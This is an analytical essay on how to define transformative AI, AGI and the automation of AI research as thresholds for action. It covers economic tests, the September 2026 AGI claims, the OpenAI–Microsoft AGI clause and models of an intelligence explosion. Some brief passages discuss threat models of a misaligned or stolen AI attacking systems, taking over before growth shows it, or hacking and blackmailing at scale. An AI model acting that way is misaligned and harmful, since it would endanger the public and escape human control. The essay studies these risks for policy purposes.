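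Weighting by wages can make a large difference. If 80 workers earn $30,000 each and 20 earn $150,000 each, the 20 receive 56% of all wages. An AI that could do only their jobs would pass, even though it couldn't do the jobs of the other 80. Pay differs even more across the world, so an AI might pass without being able to do the jobs of most people in poorer countries.

The result also depends on whether the basket of jobs is updated. Karnofsky fixed his at the jobs of 2016. If Mann's basket were updated regularly, as statisticians update the one they use for inflation, the jobs that AI had taken over would gradually drop out because employers would no longer pay people to do them. The remaining jobs would be the hardest for AI, so it could transform the economy without ever passing the test for half of the basket.

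### Hard cases

Suppose a developer builds an AI that can do most jobs but lets only its own researchers use it. World output barely changes and the AI earns nothing, so it fails both the growth test and the profit test. It also falls short of Karnofsky's rough definition, because no transition has happened. Yet a thief could already copy it, and if it were misaligned, it could immediately start attacking outside systems.

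A definition can cover a capable system that nobody uses by referring to what would happen if people used it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by a technology's potential. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's version, quoted in Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. Without that condition, the growth test can miss an unused system. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reasons that if world output were sure to grow at about 3% a year until 2100, nobody would develop transformative AI this century. But growth could be just as steady if someone developed an extremely capable system and its owners, or a government, kept it locked away.

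A profitable narrow product causes the opposite error. A program that only chose which advertisements to show might earn $100 billion, about a tenth of a percent of one year's world output, and pass the profit test without transforming the economy. An AI that did transform the economy might fail the same test if competition forced its developer to sell it cheaply. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that the average price businesses paid for a million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for) fell by 41% between March and September 2026. Customers keep much of the benefit of such a price drop, and that share doesn't appear in the developer's profits.

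The third case is a capable model that people are slow to adopt. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, show how much adoption matters. Their economic model multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of that work for which people use it. They then make assumptions about how much faster the work gets done and how often AI replaces the worker. The paper attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios for 2030.

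| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of that work where people use it | Share of all tasks affected | GDP growth in the year to 2030 | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | – | – |
| Modest change | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial change | 30% | 40% | 12% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme change | 50% | 60% | 30% | 15.4% | 11.9% |

Combining the extreme scenario's capability with the modest scenario's slow adoption gives 50% × 20%, or 10% of all tasks. That is less than in the substantial scenario, where the AI is much weaker. Judging AI by its economic effects would therefore rank the weaker system above the stronger one.

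Laws can also slow adoption. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. The world could then have very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich.

### What economists expect

Economists have largely adopted Karnofsky's definition, though they often add a requirement that the change happen quickly. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, attributes to him a definition in which the transition takes much less time than the earlier revolutions did, but his own wording doesn't include that condition. Others set a lower threshold. The *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens the papers from a September 2025 conference at Stanford, describes perhaps the most consequential economic transformation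 "since the Industrial Revolution". A change could fit that description and still be much smaller than the industrial revolution.

Most economists who have given forecasts don't expect anything close to explosive growth. In a survey described in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists predicted that if AI capabilities improve extremely rapidly by 2030, yearly US growth would reach only 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. They also expected roughly 10 million fewer jobs in that scenario, with the richest tenth holding 80% of all wealth. Economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, and that power plants and data centres take years to build.

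A more general reason for doubt is that slow steps, which economists call weak links, limit the whole process. If designing a house takes 100 days and building it takes another 100, an AI that could design it instantly would only halve the total time. Charles Jones makes this argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

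In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all economic inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. Spread over twenty years, that would add less than one percentage point to yearly growth. Yet the same AI would almost certainly pass Mann's jobs test in the United States, where Korinek and colleagues count 62% of workers in cognitive occupations. A system can therefore pass the jobs test while failing the growth test.

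According to Nolan, the economist Ben Moll thinks five conditions would all have to hold for AI to cause a growth explosion. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, and AI would have to start improving itself through automated research. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the new output. Finally, there would have to be no major AI-related cyber incident that destroyed trust and investment. If Moll is right about that last condition, growth is a particularly unreliable warning sign, because a dangerous AI could itself keep growth low.

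Optimists reply that AI will not behave like earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* observes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the standard weak-links model, which any growth economist would have recognised ten years ago. If AI and robots can eventually do every task, including the slow ones, no weak links remain. Evidence from past automation can't show whether they will. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model, which is why they stop at 2030.

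In August 2026 Moll bet on his view, on terms given in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and a partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US output per head grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a recovery from a slump wouldn't win the bet. The odds imply a 20% chance of such growth, which is high for a country that has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The terms are far more precise than any historical comparison, and the result will be known in 2034. But the 15% figure is a milestone rather than a threshold, because no one has agreed to do anything about AI if growth reaches it.

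### Acting before the effects appear

AI's measured effect on the economy is tiny so far. Bank of America's economists put it at 0.1%, against global growth of 3.5%, but they expect a productivity boom that could be ten times larger (Fortune, 2026). The current figure is uncertain. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it includes the huge sums spent on infrastructure, and it can understate the wider gains in productivity.

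AI's economic effects are small today, but Korinek and colleagues write that the economy may be either on the modest path or at the very beginning of a more extreme one. Almost all of the divergence between their three scenarios comes after 2027, partly because all three start from the same figures for 2026. None can be ruled out yet. A government that waited for growth figures to show which scenario was happening might then have very little time left to respond.

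A threshold defined by AI's effects on society would give no warning of some dangers. Muehlhauser noted that AI's impact might be more or less "locked in" well before anyone felt it. If thieves copied a model able to help build biological weapons, nobody could reliably get every copy back, but the theft would not show up in that quarter's GDP. Kokotajlo argues that AI could take over before growth accelerates. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a more gradual path, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Growth would then run at around 19% a year for several years, which would be hard to miss, but this would be a useful warning only if the dangerous abilities arrived no earlier than the growth.

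People ultimately care about AI's effects. A model that passed every exam but changed nothing would not justify reorganising a country's economy or stopping a company's research. Defining transformative AI by its effects also avoids having to guess which ability will matter most, and it lets everyone check the predictions of companies that profit from excitement about AI.

When harms build up gradually and can be repaired, AI's effects on society can serve as triggers for action. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP would restore those workers' incomes to what they would have been without AI, and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. A government could pass a law now that would start payments once labour's share fell below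 a certain level. Some people would still suffer before the payments reached them, but this harm would be far easier to repair than the harm from a pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

Many economists want governments to prepare sooner than that. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could cause a larger transformation than the industrial revolution in much less time. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, says in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes the economist John Cochrane's reply that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". Cochrane was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed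 the statement, answers that AI does need steering, because the pursuit of AGI is in practice a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

Cochrane's objection is stronger against detailed plans for an economy nobody can yet describe than against measures such as better security for the most capable models, which would be useful on almost any forecast. But developers can't use a definition based on effects to identify which models need that security before anyone has used them. Cotra's conditional version comes closest to allowing this, but applying it would require predicting a new model's effect on the world economy. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

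## Artificial general intelligence, defined by comparison with people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. A developer can compare a model with people before releasing it by giving both the same tasks.

One of the earliest definitions, quoted by METR, comes from a 1997 paper on security by Mark Gubrud. It described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Early versions of the idea often included physical work. In the coffee test, described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* and often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home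 and make a pot of coffee. Most of the field switched to narrower definitions when robotics fell behind computing, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

### Which tasks, which people and what share

Anyone who defines AGI this way has to decide which tasks count, which people the AI must match, and on what share of the tasks. Most definitions leave at least one of these open. Aguilera Briones (2026) adds in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out the conditions of the comparison, such as how much effort and access each side gets.

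Suppose a model drafts shipping contracts better than 60% of the lawyers who specialise in them. It also drafts them better than almost any other adult, because almost nobody else has ever drafted one. It is therefore better than the median specialist but worse than the best 40%, and whether it has reached "human level" depends entirely on which people it is compared with.

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's Charter of 2018, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The Charter's definition doesn't specify which humans it means or whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, software without a body might still qualify in the United States, where Korinek and colleagues put 62% of workers in cognitive occupations, but it could not in a country where most people farm or build. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's definition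 as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". This version is easier to meet because it excludes physical work and only requires the AI to equal people.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, replaced the single bar with a scale. They rate how well a system performs separately from how broad its abilities are, so a chess engine can be superhuman and still narrow. For general systems, the levels are:

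- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of those adults.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A general system is rated at a given level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones notes that the Competent AGI level fits most earlier uses of the term "AGI".

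OpenAI's definition combines ability with autonomy, but Morris and colleagues give autonomy a separate scale. The scale describes how people use a system, from a tool through a consultant, a collaborator and an expert to an agent that acts by itself. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a hospital could have a model able to run its whole network and use it only to answer engineers' questions, while a thief who copied the model could run it as an agent within hours.

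Surveys of AI researchers use a much stricter standard called high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey in which the median forecast for reaching this standard was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median forecast for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

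These dates are now too old to be much use as forecasts, but the 69-year gap is still puzzling. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring deployment as well as ability, which may explain some of the gap. They also report that asking about the same definition in different ways can change the forecast by ten to fifteen years.

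The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets an even higher bar for skill in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. He argues that there is no single human level, because people vary widely in every kind of cognitive work, and that an AI would be far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. He therefore defines grades of capability. Human-competitive AI performs at an average human level, and expert-competitive AI does most tasks as well as an expert but with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI can do roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help. Superintelligence outperforms the combined expertise of humanity.

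Aguirre concedes that no human has the range of his full AGI, which is closer to the combined range of a large group of leading experts. A system could therefore qualify as Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition and still be two grades of human skill below AGI under Aguirre's. METR's definition falls between the two, since it requires expert-level performance on nearly all non-physical work, including months-long projects.

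### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn the comparison with people into a measurement. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory over many decades by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tended to rise and fall together.

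Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and counted each as 10% of the total score. They published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (each out of 10) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
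| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
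| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability breaks down into narrower ones, each worth some of the points. Retrieval, for instance, has six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not making things up. GPT-5 earned four points for fluency and none for not making things up. The memory storage questions are ones anyone might ask a colleague, such as what address was mentioned earlier in the day or how yesterday's draft novel ended.

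The definition doesn't specify a fixed set of questions. Evaluators choose the best tests available at the time and can grade the answers by hand, so two evaluators may give the same model different total scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this so that the definition stays usable after a company trains its models on a particular test. They also recommend rewording questions to detect models that have memorized the answers.

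A score of 100% counts as AGI and requires full marks on every ability. A lower total can hide a weakness. For example, a model that scores 10 on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage has the same 90% total as one that scores 9 on all ten, but only the second could learn a new job. Hendrycks and colleagues use the first model as an example and describe its condition as a form of "amnesia".

They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. Simple addition doesn't work that way, since a surplus in one ability makes up for a shortage in another. A geometric mean would be closer to the engine:

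score = 10 × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10),

where each s is an ability's mark out of ten. The second model would still get 90%, but the first would get zero, and so would GPT-5. That seems too harsh for a model that hundreds of millions of people found useful. Any single number involves a choice of this kind, and so do the weights. If memory storage were worth 20% and the other nine shared the remainder equally, GPT-5's total would drop from 57% to about 51%.

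For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to report the whole profile as well as the total. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That prediction can't be checked against a later total, because their project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5 and no models from 2026.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI said the model probably marked the onset of AGI, and links this to the Charter's definition. Brockman was less definite, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI is now a marketing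 term.

Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that "AGI has arrived." In the same post, he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra and 400,000 more processors on the way, according to an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

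The research association AGI Society then made the comparison that neither man had offered. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) sets Astra's published results beside the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

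Combining those results with the definitions gives a mixed picture.

| Definition | Tasks | People | Share | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Conversation | Any person | – | Probably met |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging | Cognitive | Unskilled adults | Most | Met |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent | Cognitive | Median skilled adult | Most | Nobody has measured it |
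| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | Unspecified | Most | Nobody has measured it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities | Well-educated adult | All | No published score |
| High-level machine intelligence | All | Human workers | All | Not met |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Intellectual | Top experts | Roughly all | Not met |

Astra comfortably meets the easy definitions. METR already classed ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging in 2025. Astra probably passes the imitation game too, but this is less certain because the AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

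The strictest definitions are also easy to apply. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, so a model without a body does not qualify, because it cannot fit a pipe or change a dressing. For Aguirre's full AGI, the best evidence comes from ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet in 2024. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. At Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had done even one, according to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread that reposts his comments. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if the tasks are meant to test ordinary human ability, but it does little to show that Astra meets Aguirre's standard, which is the combined talent of top experts.

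Nobody could apply the definitions in between, which are closest to what most people mean by AGI. Astra passed 41.4% of one test, AutomationBench, but applying the Charter would require knowing how much of the economy's paid work Astra does better than the people who now do it. Forrester argues that Astra meets a reasonable standard and that critics keep raising it. But rating Astra Competent would require comparing it with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks, and the published benchmarks cover only some of those tasks.

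The best evidence for Astra's supporters was its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, although that score depended heavily on the software around the model. The test's makers said they were "not claiming that it is AGI". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers only one part of general intelligence, and that there may never be a single test for the whole.

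Memory would probably determine Astra's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but people disagree about what kind of memory AGI requires. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asks whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning. Brockman answers that the system must be able to learn from people and adapt to them. He considers it a detail whether its memories are in the model's weights or in notes it writes to itself, and he finds it remarkable how far models have got with note-taking.

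Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model might use its large working memory to make up for its inability to store anything, as a person with amnesia might carry a notebook. This would probably be enough for their short questions, since a model with good notes can produce an address from the day before. They expect the method to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Brockman's view seems better for judging danger, because an attack planned from notes does as much damage as one planned from memory. But if notes do fail over several weeks, that would limit the harm the model could do, and only a long test would reveal this limit.

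Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra formalised and verified it. OpenAI had therefore shown an ability that its new product had not. Someone worried about theft or misuse inside the lab would need to measure the unreleased model.

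### When AGI carried money

A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have put a lot of Microsoft's money at risk. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune reports that people saw this as possible leverage for OpenAI, and that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

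The companies first tried to fix the problem with a $100 billion profit test. According to press reports that Willison quotes, the test came from a 2023 agreement, and the figure represented roughly the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors. An accountant could come much closer to checking this test than the Charter's definition, but it had little to do with intelligence.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. In either case, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, but those rights were exclusive only until AGI arrived.

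The panel stopped OpenAI from being the only judge of a question in which it had a large financial interest. It did not make the question clearer, and the announcement did not include the definition the experts would use. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Two months later the companies changed the deal so that AGI no longer affected its terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman said at the Astra briefing that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. His announcement of the AGI era came after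 this change, so it did not affect either company's rights.

Unlike most AI thresholds, the clause had a definite consequence that a powerful company had strong reason to enforce. But the two sides had no reliable way to tell when the threshold had been reached. OpenAI would gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so each had an incentive to read a vague definition in its own favour. They eventually chose calendar dates, which are very hard to dispute.

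A safety threshold with equally vague wording would probably do worse. If a developer had to stop training once it reached AGI, it would benefit from a late verdict, while an early verdict would mostly benefit members of the public, who have no contract and no seat on the panel.

### A region with no sharp border

Some researchers think the concept itself is the problem. Aguilera Briones argues that the leading definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one. On this view, AGI resembles contested terms in politics and art, which mix description with value judgment, and better evidence about the models won't settle the argument. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those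 based on human psychology or on learning new skills.

Geoffrey Irving compares reaching AGI to arriving in a region that has no sharp border. The Midwest is one such region. Brockman says in the Stratechery interview that it includes North Dakota, where he grew up, though plenty of people might disagree. Someone who drives from New York to Iowa has certainly reached the Midwest, even if nobody can name the mile at which it happened. Brockman talks about AGI in much the same way, and he expects most people's threshold to fall somewhere around Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

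Irving's comparison is a good answer to the complaint that AGI is vague. It is a weaker answer to Aguilera Briones, because places in a region are all on the same map. A model can be far above human level in mathematics and far below it in remembering events from a few days ago, and the comparison doesn't show how to combine the two.

Still, the definitions agree more as AI improves. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than any worker would meet the Charter's definition, everything on Hendrycks's list and almost every other definition. The concept is therefore coherent enough to describe where the technology may be heading, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model qualifies, which a trigger for action requires. Like a legal alcohol limit, a developer's threshold would have to be more precise and set well below the range where the definitions disagree.

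### Human parity and danger

Even a precise definition of AGI would be a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out complex cyber campaigns against power grids or banks. None of the ten abilities in their definition of AGI directly covers either skill, though rhythm and musical judgment each count for 1% of the score. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without raising its score.

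Measures of human parity also stop rising once ability becomes superhuman. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof could not score higher. Yet abilities far beyond the human range are among the most worrying, because people have the least experience defending against them.

The case for treating parity as a sign of danger is stronger for AI that acts on its own. A model with a serious gap in its abilities needs people to fill it. If it cannot keep track of a plan for a month, someone has to do that for it, and that person may notice what is going on or refuse to continue. As the last gaps close, people lose these chances to notice or refuse. Aguirre imagines a criminal syndicate with full AGI that hacks, impersonates and blackmails thousands of victims at once, and designs new schemes. He also points out that AI doesn't tire, and that its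 owners can copy it and run it faster. A system equal to one expert can therefore quickly become equivalent to a very large organisation.

Human parity is more useful as a late limit than as a first warning. By the time an AI matches skilled people at nearly everything, developers should assume it has most of the dangerous abilities that skilled people have, so the safeguards for those abilities would need to be in place well before then.

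The Huxiu essay describes a danger that comparing AI's abilities with people's would not reveal. A company that reorganises its work around AI may cut junior jobs and let old skills fade until it can no longer operate without the system. Banks and hospitals could become this dependent on a model that has never passed any test for AGI. The essay proposes watching for when people can no longer take over the work from AI, in addition to when AI becomes able to replace them.

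OpenAI's leaders have also looked for a different target. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. A few months later, he and Pachocki said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. That goal is narrower than matching people at everything, but it has more direct consequences for how fast AI improves. They said they would "define what that means" when they got there, so for now the goal has the same weakness as the Charter.

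## AI that can automate AI research

A system able to do a leading lab's research would matter even if it could do little else, because its owners would almost certainly use it to develop its successor. The successor would be better at the same job and could help build the next model sooner. The people who have to react, such as safety testers and legislators, would still work at human speed. If testers need six months to assess a new model and research runs at four times its old pace, the lab will make what used to be two years' worth of progress before they finish.

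Many researchers therefore treat the automation of AI research as the most important threshold, ahead of human parity or a change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. They suggest that planners who assume a slow timeline should reconsider once AI has substantially automated more than half of that research.

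### From Good's machine to Karnofsky's process

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

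Good's argument assumes a machine with broader abilities than an intelligence explosion requires. A machine that was skilled enough at designing AI could drive the explosion even if it couldn't write a good sonnet. Good also assumed that the improvements would keep coming, but each might be harder to find than the last.

In 2021, Karnofsky described a process for automating scientific and technological advancement (PASTA), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a collection of separate systems, none of them much like a person. Unlike the science condition in his definition of transformative AI, PASTA doesn't depend on historians later crediting a technology with a revolution. But it covers all of science, including fields where experiments involve growing crops or waiting for patients to recover. Automating only AI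 research is a smaller task, since most of the work is code and most of the experiments run on computers.

AI research can be automated to different degrees. In a passage quoted by Lifland, Amodei points out that labs have for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code for filtering data. He calls the other extreme "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. A threshold has to fall somewhere between those long-standing uses and full RSI.

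### Milestones defined by what a company would give up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the range into milestones and defines two of them by which staff or tools a company would rather lose.

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put it.
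- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

The last of these again compares AI with people, and is close to Aguirre's full AGI. The other two don't require listing every task in a job and grading the AI on each one. They are also easier to meet than they seem. For example, a lab might finish ten software projects a month with engineers and AI together, four with AI alone, and three with engineers alone. If it had to choose, it would keep the AI, so it has an Automated Coder. But without the engineers, it would finish only four projects a month instead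 of ten. The same can be true of a Superhuman AI Researcher, although Lifland describes that milestone as full automation of AI research.

An Automated Coder would be worth as much to a company as all of its software engineers. No company is going to dismiss its engineers to test whether an AI meets that standard, so the evidence has to come from asking people. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is a large share of a team, but it falls short of the Automated Coder standard.

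OpenAI has its own milestone, the "research intern", which *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal on schedule. Such a system may still need plenty of supervision. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

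### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

Whether automated research would lead to an explosion depends on a race between two effects. Better AI adds research effort, but it also uses up the easy improvements. Economists have a standard way of writing this down. Let A be the level of a lab's software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing, and let E be research effort. Then

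percentage growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

While people do the research, the effort put into it, E, grows only as fast as the lab can hire. If AI does the research, E rises with A. In the simplest case, E equals A, and the growth rate of A becomes k × A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

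Here are the results with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |

At β = 0.8, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in just under four years. Software cannot improve without limit, so the formula must stop holding before then. It does not show when, and software might improve a thousandfold first. At β = 1.25, AI still does all the research and makes progress, but there is no explosion.

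The outcome therefore depends heavily on β, but there is little evidence of its real value. One way to estimate it is to find a field where progress stayed steady while effort rose, because the extra effort must then have just offset the extra difficulty. The classic case is computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over the period while effort doubled about four times, which puts β at roughly 0.2 if λ is 1. On its own, that value would favour an explosion, but their estimate for the whole American economy was about 3, which counts strongly against one.

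AI software has a shorter history, and labs publish little about how many people worked on each improvement. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled an explosion in 2025 using values of λ/β from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, where any value above 1 means acceleration. With λ = 1, the middle value corresponds to a β of about 0.83, which is close to the first row of the table, but the last row is also well within the range.

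### Scarce computing power

The calculation so far leaves out chips. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a lab with a million tireless automated researchers would still have to share the same computers among them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple version in which labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C) matter equally:

E = √(L × C).

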